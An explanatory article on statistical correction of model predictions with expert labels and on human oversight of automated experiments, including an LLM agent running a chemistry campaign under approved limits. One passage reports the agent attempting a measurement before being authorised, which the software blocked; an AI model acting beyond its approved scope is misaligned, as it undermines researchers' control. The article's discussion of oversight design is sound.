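estimate = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (y − f).

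The first sum runs over the unlabelled cases and the second over the labelled ones. If both groups come from the same population, the predictions cancel on average, leaving the average expert label. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the model is, as long as it was not trained on the labelled cases.

The two groups are separate, so their variances add:

variance = Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n.

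N is usually large, which makes the first term small, so the width of the interval depends mainly on how much the model's errors vary from case to case. A model that overstated every melting point by exactly 10 degrees would give the same interval as a perfect model.

For the laboratory, a flag counts as a prediction of 1 and no flag as 0. The calculation has five steps:

1. The classifier flags 2,850 of the 9,500 unlabelled images, so the average prediction is 0.30.
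2. In the audit sample, label minus prediction is −1 for the 50 false alarms, +1 for the 25 missed defects and 0 for the other 425 images. The average is −25/500, or −0.05.
3. The corrected estimate is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25.
4. The variance of the differences is 75/500 − 0.05² = 0.1475, which gives 0.000295 when divided by 500. The variance of the predictions is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, which gives 0.000022 when divided by 9,500.
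5. The sum is 0.000317 and its square root is 0.0178. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.5 percentage points, so the interval is 21.5% to 28.5%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that survey statisticians already knew their formula for estimating an average as the "difference estimator". Their method also covers medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients. In each case, the analyst works out how prediction errors distort the quantity of interest, estimates that distortion from the labelled cases and removes it.

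### Tuning the weight on the predictions

The corrected interval is only slightly narrower than the one from expert labels alone. With a worse classifier it would be wider, because the formula relies fully on the predictions, whatever their quality. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the predictions a weight, λ:

estimate = average label + λ × (average prediction on unlabelled cases − average prediction on labelled cases).

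A weight of 0 ignores the predictions, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The estimate is unbiased at any fixed weight.

Suppose that, by chance, 33% of the images in a random sample were flagged, compared with 30% of the rest. The sample would probably also contain too many defects. In the audit, 67% of flagged images showed a defect and 7% of the others did, so 3 extra percentage points of flagged images would add about 1.8 points to the sample's defect rate. A weight of 1 would subtract all 3 points, which is too much.

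The best weight for an average is

λ = Cov(y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)],

where Cov(y, f) measures how closely labels and predictions vary together. The expert found defects in 100 of the flagged images, so the covariance is 100/500 − 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.125. The weight is then 0.125 / (1.053 × 0.21), or about 0.57.

The variance of y − 0.57f is 0.1875 − 2 × 0.57 × 0.125 + 0.57² × 0.21, or about 0.113. Dividing by 500 and adding the small term for the unlabelled images gives a variance of 0.000234 for the estimate, so the margin of error is 3.0 percentage points. The estimate stays at 25% because the classifier flagged 30% of both the labelled and the unlabelled images.

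| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions treated as data | 30% | 29.1% to 30.9% |
| 500 expert labels alone | 25% | 21.2% to 28.8% |
| Corrected predictions | 25% | 21.5% to 28.5% |
| Corrected predictions, weight 0.57 | 25% | 22.0% to 28.0% |

Most of the benefit here comes from removing bias, which the expert labels do even without the classifier. Adding the classifier's predictions narrows the interval by about a fifth, as much as if the expert had labelled about 800 images instead of 500.

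A laboratory can estimate this reduction in labels before starting a study. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), predictions reduce the number of labels needed to estimate an average by roughly a fraction R², the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions explain. For the microscope images, R² is 0.125² / (0.1875 × 0.21), or about 0.40, which is consistent with the reduction of nearly 40% from 800 labels to 500. The paper's formulas were noticeably inaccurate with fewer than 20 labels.

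### Two scientific demonstrations

Cells often modify proteins chemically after making them. Biologists wanted to know whether these modifications are more common in disordered regions, the parts of a protein with no fixed shape. An earlier study identified the disordered regions from AlphaFold's predicted structures and treated the predictions as data. Angelopoulos and colleagues repeated the analysis on 10,803 data points with known answers and hid most of the answers in each of 100 trials.

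The study estimated an odds ratio, which is above 1 if modifications and disorder tend to occur together. Treating predictions as data gave a ratio that was much too high and a confidence interval that was far too narrow. Showing that the ratio was above 1 took 316 labels with prediction-powered inference and 799 without the predictions.

The second demonstration estimated the share of galaxies with spiral arms. A computer-vision model supplied the predictions, and volunteers in the citizen-science project Galaxy Zoo 2 supplied the labels. Establishing that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 labels with the predictions and 449 without. The interval based on predictions alone did not contain the true share.

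Both demonstrations needed about 60% fewer labels, but the saving depends heavily on how good the predictions are. In tests on gene expression and health insurance, it was only about 15%. For the galaxies, the "true" share was only the volunteers' collective opinion.

### Cross-prediction

The label counts in these comparisons leave out the labels that trained the model. This is reasonable for AlphaFold, which anyone can use, but not for a laboratory that has to train a model on its own few labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that if the laboratory uses the same labels for training and correction, overfitting would make the confidence intervals too narrow. Setting some labels aside for the correction avoids this problem but leaves fewer for each task.

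Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, use every label for both tasks. If the laboratory had 500 labels but no classifier, it could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the labelled images at random into ten groups of 50.
2. Train ten models, leaving a different group out of each one's training data.
3. Have every model predict all the unlabelled images, and average these predictions.
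4. For each labelled image, subtract the prediction of the one model that did not train on it from the expert label. Add the average of these 500 differences to the average prediction.

Zrnic and Candès tested cross-prediction by estimating the share of the Amazon rainforest lost between 2000 and 2015. Reliable labels came largely from field visits, and satellite images covered the whole forest. With 319, 638 or 957 labels, cross-prediction gave narrower intervals than either splitting the labels or ignoring the satellite images. The intervals also varied less from one random division of the data to another. The main drawback is having to train ten models instead of one, which is easy for a small model but may be impractical for a large one.

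### Choosing the labels that narrow the interval most

So far, the expert has labelled a random sample, but it makes sense to label more of the cases that the model is likely to get wrong, because those labels narrow the interval more. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) gives each case its own probability π of receiving an expert label. Every case contributes its prediction f to the average, and every case with an expert label y also contributes (y − f)/π. Dividing by π keeps the estimate unbiased, for the same reason that weighting corrects an error rate calculated from selectively chosen labels.

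With M cases in total, the variance is

(1/M) × { Var(y) + average of [(y − f)² × (1/π − 1)] }.

A case adds a lot to the variance of the estimate if the model's error is large and the chance of selecting the case for labeling, π, is small. The best π is proportional to the typical size of the model's error. Nobody knows that size in advance, so for a two-class model Zrnic and Candès instead use the uncertainty implied by the model's output, 2 × min(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to one of the classes.

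They tested the method on existing data, measuring how many labels it saved at the same interval width.

| Estimate | Saved compared with labels alone | Saved compared with random labels plus predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's political messaging after the 2020 election | over 85% | about 25% |
| Relationship between age and income in California | about 80% | over 60% |
| Link between protein modification and disorder | over 75% | 20% to 25% |

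For Biden's approval and protein disorder, most of the saving in labels comes from using the model's predictions, and a smaller part comes from choosing which examples to label. The large gain for income came from a separate model that Zrnic and Candès trained to predict how large the first model's errors would be.

### When the stated uncertainty is wrong

Active inference remains unbiased when the stated uncertainty is wrong, but the interval can become wider. The microscope classifier is a good example, because it is overconfident about its high-scoring images. Suppose the laboratory has a new batch of 10,000 similar images, the audit's error rates still hold and the expert can label about 500 images. The formula gives these margins, with the original weight of 1 on the predictions:

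| How the laboratory chooses labels | Scored 0.95 | Scored 0.65 | Scored 0.10 | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 100 | 50 | 350 | 3.4 |
| In proportion to stated uncertainty | 43 | 152 | 304 | 3.8 |
| Halfway between the two | 72 | 101 | 327 | 3.4 |
| Using the audit's error rates | 140 | 99 | 261 | 3.2 |

Choosing which images to label by the classifier's stated uncertainty is worse than choosing them at random. A quarter of the 2,000 images scored 0.95 are false alarms, but the laboratory would label only 43 of the 2,000, so each false alarm it found would count for 46 images. The margin of error is about the same as with no classifier. If the laboratory uses the audit's error rates instead, active inference helps, but only a little.

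Zrnic and Candès recommend mixing the uncertainty rule with random selection, as in the third row. They also found that active inference could do worse than random selection when the model had trained on only ten examples. Retraining the model after every 100 new answers fixed this. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) likewise attributes noisy estimates to extreme selection probabilities and proposes a more robust sampling method.

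Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, learn from data how the probability of selecting an item for expert labelling should vary with the model's stated uncertainty, choosing the curve that minimises the variance of the final estimate. Their main example uses chest X-rays to compare the odds of an enlarged heart in patients aged 40 or over with the odds in younger patients. There are fewer younger patients, and the model is probably less accurate for them. An error in a small group changes the odds ratio more than the same error in a large one, so the best allocation of labels depends on group size as well as uncertainty. When experts labelled 10% to 20% of the scans, the method was nearly as precise as a random sample with three times as many labels and no predictions.

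### Narrower intervals from the same labels

Other recent methods use the labels more efficiently without changing which cases experts label. A single correction for all cases does not account for the model being more accurate on some cases than others. In the audit, label minus prediction averaged −0.25 for images scored 0.95, −0.50 for those scored 0.65 and +0.07 for those scored 0.10. *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (Kher, Oikonomou and Zampetakis, 2025) uses a decision tree to divide the cases into groups, calculates a correction for each group and weights it by the group's share of the unlabelled data.

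On six standard datasets, this method gave intervals 4% to 20% narrower than those from PPI++. A 20% narrower interval would otherwise require 56% more labels. But the tree needs enough labels in every group, so it is less useful for very small samples.

Keeping the model's probabilities instead of converting them to yes or no can also help. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that this choice can materially affect the precision of a corrected regression when a language model supplies the labels. For the microscope images, using the raw scores, or a separate correction for each score, would narrow the tuned interval only slightly, from 22.0%–28.0% to about 22.1%–27.9%.

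A laboratory may also want to watch the interval as labels arrive and stop labeling when it is narrow enough. Ordinary 95% intervals don't allow for this, because each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) provides intervals for an average that remain valid whenever the analyst stops.

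### Language models as annotators

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label text, for example by political ideology, and then analyse the labels statistically. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often this leads to the wrong conclusion. They used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published research, producing 13 million labels, and compared the results for 2,361 hypotheses with those from human labels.

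The best models tested led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest for about half. These errors were most common when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance. Careful wording of the prompt made very little difference on average, but a dishonest researcher who picked a convenient model and prompt could produce a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect. Newer models may make fewer labelling errors, but labelling accuracy explained only a small part of the risk of a wrong conclusion in this study.

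Using 100 human labels alone gave a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and machine labels without correction. Correction methods brought the rate down to its intended level, but the share of real effects missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because a corrected interval must be wide enough to allow for the model's errors. A researcher with few human labels may not have enough evidence to detect a small effect.

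Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, measured how much the language model contributes to such a correction. They had four fairly small models answer survey questions about diet, economics and politics as if the models were the participants. The uncorrected answers were wrong by 35% to 86% on average, depending on how the researchers prompted or trained the models. Correcting them with 100 human answers and a tuned weight reduced the average error to between 3% and 5%.

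The 100 people's answers alone would also have given an unbiased estimate, and the language models added, at best, as much precision as 14 more people would have. With a fixed weight of 1, the corrected estimates were less precise than the human answers alone, so tuning the weight is worth the small extra effort. Krsteski and colleagues also advise using most of the human answers for the correction and fewer for training the model.

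Averaging labels from several language models is a poor substitute for correcting the estimate with expert labels, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) found that these averages could still bias trends over time. It tested a correction that uses human labels for texts sampled from each decade with known probabilities. Sampling from each decade matters because a model's errors may change with the language of the period, and a correction estimated from all decades together could leave a false trend in place.

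Researchers can make these corrections with existing software. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists packages and the analyses each supports. Researchers need to check whether a package corrects errors in the outcome, the explanatory variables or both, because a method designed for one may not work for the other.

### When the labels come from a different population

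The correction works only if the labelled cases represent the cases in the estimate. Suppose again that the supplier's improved process cuts the share of defective images to 5%. In the audit, the classifier flagged 80% of defective images and 13.3% of sound ones. At those rates, it will flag 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.133, or 16.7%, of the new images. Subtracting the old correction of 5 points gives 11.7%, more than twice the true share.

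The old labels are still useful if only the mix has changed. The laboratory can calculate

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate),

which gives (0.167 − 0.133) / (0.80 − 0.133), or 5%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues used a version of this method to count plankton photographed by an underwater instrument. The classifier had trained on images up to 2012, and they used expert labels from 2013 to correct its count for 2014, when the ratio of plankton to debris had changed. Their interval contained the true number, but the interval based on uncorrected predictions did not. The laboratory would need new labels for a new microscope, as it would for recalibration.

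### When the expert is wrong too

The correction treats expert labels as the truth, so their errors carry over into the estimate. If the expert overlooks one defect in five, the corrected share will be about 20% instead of 25%. More labels will only narrow the interval around 20%.

Errors that the expert and the model share are particularly hard to detect. Suppose 4% of all images show a crack too faint for either to detect. The difference between the expert's label and the model's prediction is then zero for these images, so the corrected estimate is still 4 percentage points too low. The error can't be seen in the data, and the apparent agreement makes the confidence interval narrower.

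Annotators can miss many cases in routine labelling. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled more than 10,000 pieces of text for characteristics of the speaker, such as being vegetarian, and an expert later reviewed disputed cases. The labels the annotators had assigned were usually right, but for many characteristics they had missed about half of the examples. A language model had caught some of these. Because the expert reviewed only disputed cases, the annotators probably found a larger share across the whole collection, but the review could not find examples that both they and the model had missed.

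### When the event is rare

The interval formula needs enough errors in the sample to estimate how much they vary. A random sample of 500 images will probably miss a defect that affects only one image in 1,000. If it does, and the classifier never flags the defect, every label matches the classifier's prediction. The estimated variance is then zero, and the formula gives an estimate of 0% for the share of images with the defect, with no uncertainty.

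An exact calculation for small counts avoids this absurd result. With no defects in 500 images, it gives an upper limit of about 0.6%, which is valid but six times the true rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide versions of their method that do not rely on large samples, but these give wider intervals. The expert would have to label about 10,000 random images to find even ten examples of the defect. Selecting images by a score can reduce this number, but only if the score is higher for images with the defect.

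## Steering an experiment while it runs

The 10,000 microscope images already exist, so the laboratory can correct its estimate at any time. In an automated experiment, the data arrive one measurement at a time, and each result affects what the software measures next. If the software takes measurements in the wrong place, no later correction can supply the ones it never made, so the expert has to step in while the experiment is running.

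### One cycle of Bayesian optimisation

Suppose a microscope has taken a quick picture of a surface, and a scientist wants to find the spot that responds most strongly to a voltage. Measuring a response takes much longer than taking the picture, so the microscope can test only a few spots. Bayesian optimisation repeats five steps:

1. A model, often a Gaussian process, learns from the spots measured so far.
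2. The model predicts the response at every other spot, with an uncertainty for each prediction.
3. A formula called the acquisition function turns each prediction and its uncertainty into a score, and the software chooses the spot with the highest score.
4. The microscope measures that spot.
5. The software adds the result to its data and updates the model.

A simple acquisition function is the upper confidence bound, μ + δσ, where μ is the prediction, σ is its uncertainty and δ is a number that the scientist sets. Another is expected improvement, the average amount by which a spot should beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero:

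EI = (μ − best) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), with z = (μ − best)/σ.

Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the height of the standard bell curve. If the best response so far is 78, three unmeasured spots might score as follows:

| Spot | Prediction | Uncertainty | Score with δ = 1 | Score with δ = 2 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 2 | 82 | 84 | 2.2 |
| B | 70 | 10 | 80 | 90 | 1.2 |
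| C | 50 | 15 | 65 | 80 | 0.2 |

Expected improvement and the upper confidence bound with δ = 1 both pick spot A. With δ = 2, the upper confidence bound sends the microscope to B, and a rule that always picks the most uncertain spot would send it to C. The model is the same in every case, so the choice depends entirely on a setting that a person controls.

Suppose the microscope measures 85 at B, 15 above the prediction. For a nearby spot D, the prediction was 65 with an uncertainty of 10, and in the model, the correlation between B and D is 0.6. If measurement noise is negligible, D's prediction rises by 0.6 × 15 = 9, to 74, and its uncertainty falls to 10 × √(1 − 0.6²) = 8. The next cycle starts from these new values.

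### Leaving the fast decisions to the machine

Electron microscopes can now collect data faster than anyone can look at it. In the opinion piece *Human-in-the-loop*, Kalinin, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that software should command the microscope directly, at the instrument's own speed. A human operator would watch the experiment at a slower pace and adjust the software's policy, the rule by which it chooses its next action. They predict that this will make research with some electron microscopes 10 to 100 times more efficient, but expect much smaller gains with slow instruments such as scanning tunnelling microscopes, where automation mainly saves the operator from tedious work.

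Kalinin and colleagues argue that an operator is needed because an experiment's objective differs from its reward. The objective might be a more stable material for solar cells, and it may take years to find out whether an experiment helped. The reward is a number available immediately, such as the height of a peak in a spectrum. Software can only optimize the reward, and it may do so in ways that don't advance the objective, much as the molecule generator learned to exploit its predictor's mistakes.

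### What the expert watches

In *Building Workflows for Interactive Human in the Loop Automated Experiment (hAE)* (2024), Pratiush, Roccapriore and colleagues used stored electron-microscope data from nanoparticles to test ways of monitoring such an experiment. Their software used deep kernel learning, in which a neural network reduces the patch of image around each spot to a few numbers and a Gaussian process makes predictions from them. A measurement at one spot therefore affects the predictions for similar-looking spots anywhere in the image.

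The operator can follow several signals:

- The learning curve shows the model's average uncertainty after each measurement. It may fall steadily, drop quickly and then level off, or move in jumps.
- The uncertainty map shows where the model still has little to go on.
- The path across the sample shows whether the software keeps returning to the same place.
- A second path, through a chart that groups patches by appearance, shows whether the software keeps measuring the same kind of structure in different places.

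The paths were important because the software often explored widely at first and then got stuck in one area, particularly when the patches were small and the rule favoured uncertain spots. Pratiush and colleagues found no combination of settings that reliably prevented this. They also tracked the uncertainty of each spot just before measuring it, but this signal was very noisy, probably because many arrangements of particles gave nearly the same response.

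A falling learning curve is only weak evidence of progress, because the uncertainty it tracks is the model's own estimate. Kalinin (2026), in *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy*, warns that neither of the two neural-network methods he tested guarantees calibrated uncertainty when software chooses the measurements. A sensible precaution is to take every tenth measurement at a random spot and compare the result with the prediction. These measurements provide a small sample for checking the model, and they also move the software out of any area where it has got stuck.

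### What the expert can change

| Control | Example of a change | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Look for a different peak in the spectrum | Earlier measurements may cover the new target poorly |
| Balance of exploration | Raise δ from 1 to 2 | Fewer measurements near the best known spots |
| Allowed region | Measure only along the edges of crystals | Anything interesting elsewhere goes unseen |
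| Patch size | Include more of each spot's surroundings | The model has to be retrained |
| Stopping | Stop after 20 measurements without improvement | The software may simply be stuck |

Small changes to the target can greatly change where the software measures next. When Pratiush and colleagues defined the target as the signal within a range of energies and gradually moved the ends of that range, the software's next choice jumped between several separate areas of the sample. It therefore makes sense to preview the next few choices before applying a new target. The earlier measurements remain usable because the laboratory can rescore the stored spectra in moments.

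The expert also has to decide what the experiment is for. In simulated campaigns on stored data, Kalinin found that the best model and the best way of choosing measurements depended on whether the goal was to locate the strongest response or to learn how structure affects response. Simple rules for choosing measurements did well in these tests. He also let the software control when to correct for drift, the slow movement of the sample under the microscope. Corrections made the positions much more accurate but left less time for collecting spectra.

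Sometimes an expert can't name a target in advance. In *Novelty-Driven Target-Space Discovery in Automated Electron and Scanning Probe Microscopy*, Pratiush, Barakati and colleagues (2026) had the software look for unfamiliar responses. For each spot, it draws a plausible response from the model's prediction and scores it by its average distance from the closest results in a reference set. If the reference results are 10, 11 and 12 and the software uses the closest two, a response of 12.5 scores 1 and a response of 30 scores 18.5. They tested the method on stored data and then ran it on an electron microscope. An expert still has to choose the number that summarises each spectrum, and the software will miss anything new that this number does not reflect.

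### Voting on early results

The BOARS system (Bayesian optimised active recommender system) builds a target from the expert's reactions to the first few spectra. *A dynamic Bayesian optimized active recommender system* (Biswas, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares this to how social media feeds learn from likes.

The user rates each spectrum as bad (0), good (1) or very good (2). The first spectrum with a vote above 0 becomes the target. For each later spectrum that the user likes, the user also chooses a preference p, from 0 to 1, for how strongly it should change the target:

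new target = [(1 − p) × V × old target + p × v × new spectrum] / [(1 − p) × V + p × v].

Here v is the new vote and V is the total of the earlier votes. If the first spectrum got a vote of 1 and the second gets a vote of 2 with p = 0.5, the new target is one third the first spectrum and two thirds the second. With p = 0.8, the second spectrum would make up 89% of the target.

During voting, each spot's score is its spectrum's similarity to the target plus a bonus for the vote. Once the user is satisfied, the software fixes the target, rescores the earlier spectra by similarity alone and continues without the user's input. The user can't resume voting later, which is a drawback if something more interesting turns up halfway through the experiment.

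Biswas and colleagues first tried BOARS on stored data from two films of lead titanate, whose electrical polarisation can be switched by a voltage. The user voted for spectra that looked symmetrical. After ten votes and 200 automatic choices, the software estimated the similarity to the target across all 2,500 points. Replacing an ordinary Gaussian process with deep kernel learning reduced the mean squared error from 0.066 to 0.050 on the first film but only from 0.059 to 0.058 on the second. On the first film, the visible surface pattern was only weakly related to symmetry, and the ordinary Gaussian process followed the pattern too closely.

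They then ran the system on a working microscope, with ten initial spectra and 100 further choices. The run took less than 30 minutes, compared with 15 to 24 hours to measure all 16,384 points. Nearly all the time saved came from measuring less than 1% of the points, which any selection rule could do. They did no run without votes for comparison, so the benefit of voting is unknown. The search was also fairly easy, because most of the film matched the target well.

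Ten random spectra are a small sample to base a target on. If an unusual behaviour occurs at 1% of spots, there is a 90% chance that none of the ten will show it, in which case the user will never get to vote for it.

### Adding an expert's sketch to a phase map

An expert who already knows something about the answer can give that knowledge to the model directly. In *Human-In-the-Loop for Bayesian Autonomous Materials Phase Mapping*, Adams, McDannald and colleagues (2023) let a user pause the experiment and draw on the current phase map, which shows the crystal structures that form as the proportions of a material's ingredients change. The user can outline a region that probably has one structure, draw a likely boundary between structures, or mark an area worth exploring.

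The model is a Gaussian process that treats materials with similar compositions as likely to share a structure. When the user outlines a region, the software changes the similarity of two materials to

similarity = β₁ × closeness in composition + β₂ × g,

where g is 1 if both materials are inside the outline or both are outside it, and 0 otherwise. The ratio of β₂ to β₁ expresses how confident the user is, and Adams and colleagues set the two equal.

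Without the sketch, two materials with a closeness of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 have a correlation of 0.1 in the model. If both are inside the outline, their correlation rises to (0.1 + 1)/2, or 0.55. If the outline runs between two neighbouring materials with a closeness of 0.8, their correlation drops to 0.8/2, or 0.4. The formula also raises the correlation between materials that are both outside the outline, even if their structures differ. An expert who draws a single region may not intend that.

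Adams and colleagues tested the method by simulating an experiment with stored X-ray measurements of iron–gallium–palladium alloys. After five measurements and no human input, the model put each boundary halfway between measured materials, far from the true boundaries. When the user added a sketch, the predicted boundaries followed the user's lines. Outlining a region changed the predictions for more materials than drawing a boundary did. Adams and colleagues report that appropriate input significantly improves the map.

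The sketches in this test were based on the known correct map, so the test shows what an expert who is nearly right can contribute. An expert who is wrong could do lasting harm, because outlining a region reduces the model's uncertainty there and makes the software less likely to measure it. Marking an area to explore can restrict the software even more. The demonstrated version multiplies the score of every material outside the area by zero, so the software never measures there. An alternative adds a bonus to scores inside the area, which is safer when the expert is unsure.

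### Letting chemists override the algorithm

In drug discovery, laboratories often test molecules in batches, and a chemist has time to review each batch. *Collaborative Intelligence in Sequential Experiments* (He, Hua and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for finding peptides (short chains of amino acids) that meet several requirements at once, such as killing bacteria without being toxic. There are about 3.5 × 10³² possible peptides of up to 25 amino acids. In the paper's example, the laboratory can test 5,000 of them, in 50 rounds of 100.

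A model predicts each peptide's properties and estimates epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. The algorithm then recommends two groups of peptides, one likely to succeed and one likely to improve the model. The chemist sees the predictions and uncertainties, rejects unpromising recommendations and chooses the final batch. The laboratory's results are fed back into the model before the next round.

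On a dataset of therapeutic peptides, He and colleagues report that algorithms and experts working together were at least twice as efficient at finding promising molecules as either working alone. Results improved further with more knowledgeable experts, and were better when the algorithm delegated decisions to people than the other way round.

This is stronger evidence for expert input than the microscope run, because it compares the chemist and algorithm together with each alone. But performance on an existing dataset does not show how many new drugs the method would find. The chemist chooses only from the algorithm's recommendations, so a good peptide that the algorithm never recommends stays untested.

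### The Toronto campaign

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the University of Toronto gave more freedom to a software agent based on a language model. The agent chose which chemical samples to measure and interpreted the results. A researcher approved its limits once, at the start.

The aim was to find the best way to oxidize p-toluidine, a simple compound, into an orange dye-like compound. The agent proposed six oxidant systems at four strengths each, plus four controls, and chemists reviewed the plan. People then prepared the 28 samples by hand in the wells of a plastic plate. An instrument separated each sample into its components and recorded their masses and how they absorbed light.

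The researcher approved the objective, the wells, the measuring method, the injection volume and a maximum of 20 injections, each measuring one sample. A separate switch allowed the agent to act. For each measurement, the agent chose a well and the software checked the request against the limits. After the instrument finished, standard analysis tools extracted the signals, which the agent interpreted before choosing the next well.

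The agent made 465 tool calls during the campaign, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them. Eight were duplicates, such as a request for a well already in the queue. Three came when the instrument was busy or its queue was full. The last was an attempt to run a sample before the researcher had switched the agent on. The agent then posted a request for permission.

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the campaign record without a new approval. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough. The case still exposed a weakness in the software, which enforced the limits on the agent but did not stop people from changing them without approval.

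The instrument measured all 28 wells, counting some injections made before approval, and produced usable data from 26. The agent flagged the other two as possible failed sample transfers and marked a third well as a poor-quality draw. Organic chemists confirmed its failure assignments and its readings of the spectra. The team also made a pure sample of the product, and it matched the signal the agent had identified. The researcher asked for both failed wells to be measured again, but neither yielded usable data. The instrument was in use when the agent resubmitted one, and there is no record that the other was injected again.

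Potassium permanganate at the highest strength gave the most product, about 30% of the theoretical maximum. The best results from three other oxidants were 7% to 8% of that amount and too close together to rank. The agent had to look for the product directly, because some oxidants used up nearly all the starting material but made very little product.

The four permanganate wells, from the lowest strength to the highest, gave 30%, 78%, 27% and 100% of the best result. This uneven pattern could be real chemistry, or something may have gone wrong in one well. A second analysis with the instrument maker's software found the same pattern, but it used the same measurements. Each condition had just one well, so only repeating the reactions would settle the matter.

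The researcher asked for every well, so the campaign did not test whether the agent could choose the right wells when injections were limited. Liu and colleagues therefore replayed the stored measurements in 23 simulated campaigns. The agent found the best well in all 14 campaigns with at least eight injections and in two of the three with four. It typically reached that well around the seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for random selection. When it had enough injections for the whole plate, it went through the wells in order and reached the best one only on the 21st injection. The limit that the expert approves can therefore change how the agent searches, although this happened in a single run. Liu and colleagues did not compare the agent with Bayesian optimisation or a simple fixed schedule, so it isn't clear that the task needed a language model.

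### Approving every step or approving the limits

In Liu and colleagues' work, the longest period without a message from the researcher was 8 hours 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. If each submission had needed approval and nobody had been available, the instrument could have stood idle for most of that time. Liu and colleagues did not test this by running a campaign in which someone approved every step.

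Even when the researcher is nearby, waiting for responses can add hours to an experiment. At 15 minutes per injection, the figure used in the replays, 20 injections take five hours. If the researcher takes ten minutes on average to respond to each request, the campaign takes another 3 hours 20 minutes. The chemists in He and colleagues' study can instead review a whole batch at once, and since a round of laboratory tests may last weeks, an afternoon of review adds little to the total time.

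The two arrangements also miss different errors:

| Error | Approval of every step | Approval of limits |
|---|---|---|
| Request outside the limits | Caught if the expert notices | Blocked automatically |
| Poor choice within the limits | May be caught beforehand | Goes ahead |
| Misread result | May be caught before the next step | Can affect many later steps |
| Failed sample transfer | Invisible until the result arrives | Invisible until the result arrives |

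The main risk of approving only the limits is that the agent will misread a result. If it had mistaken an impurity for the product, it could have repeated the mistake in all 16 results before the researcher's next message. The chemists' review found no such mistake, but one successful campaign is little evidence of how often an agent will make one. Approving every step gives an expert more chances to notice a mistake, provided that the expert keeps reading the requests carefully.

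A rough rule is to require approval for a step when

chance of a bad step × chance that the expert catches it × cost of the damage > cost of waiting.

Suppose 2% of requests are bad, an expert catches 70% of the bad ones, and each check delays the experiment by ten minutes. If a bad injection wastes 15 minutes, checking saves an average of about 13 seconds per request, which does not justify the delay. If a bad step could disable the instrument for three days, checking saves an average of about an hour per request, which is well worth the delay.

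A laboratory can therefore approve limits for routine measurements and require separate approval for risky steps and for changes to the limits. Getting a change approved has to be quick and easy, or busy researchers will bypass the process, as they did in Toronto. The limits also need to cover chemical hazards, because the Toronto checks controlled access to the instrument but did not assess whether an experiment was dangerous. It would also help to pause the campaign after certain results, such as two failed samples in a row, until someone has looked at them. Liu and colleagues have not yet tested such a pause, and nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign.

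## Finding malfunctions and unexpected results that automatic checks miss

The Toronto agent flagged two wells as failed sample transfers, a fault that chemists know to look for. Unexpected faults are harder to catch because nobody has written a check for them. Discoveries can go unnoticed for the same reason, and they often look like faults at first.

### Why automatic checks miss things

An automatic check compares new data with a rule or with a pattern learned from earlier data. For example, a laboratory's software might reject microscope images that are too dark or out of focus. If a loose lens starts to double every edge, the images could still pass both tests, and a crack-detection classifier might label the second edge as a crack.

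A classifier's confidence is not a reliable way to catch malfunctions, because it can be highest for images unlike any in the training data. A simple defect classifier multiplies each feature of an image by a weight and adds the results to get the log-odds of a defect. If an ordinary image has log-odds of 2, the classifier gives a defect a probability of 0.88. A camera fault that makes every feature five times too large raises the log-odds to 10 and the probability to more than 0.9999. Deep networks can fail in the same way.

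An optimiser has a different weakness because it treats a faulty measurement as a real result. In the earlier example of Bayesian optimisation, the best response so far was 78 and the model predicted 70 at spot B. Suppose an electrical spike produces a reading of 120 there. That is 50 above the prediction, so the prediction for nearby spot D rises by 0.6 × 50 = 30, from 65 to 95, and the microscope measures D next. Ordinary readings around B will eventually lower the predictions, but 120 remains the best result. The expected improvement over 120 is then close to zero everywhere, so a rule that stops after 20 measurements without improvement will end the search.

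The software chooses only unmeasured spots, so it never measures B again. An easy remedy is to repeat any record-breaking measurement before adding it to the data. This adds few measurements, since 100 measurements in random order set a new record about five times on average, although an optimiser will set more because it looks for high values.

An expert can also use information that the automatic check doesn't have. The raw recording may show that the reading of 120 came from a single spike, and the expert may know that the instrument produces such spikes when a nearby pump starts. A second instrument can show whether the response is real.

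### A neutron-star merger hidden by noise

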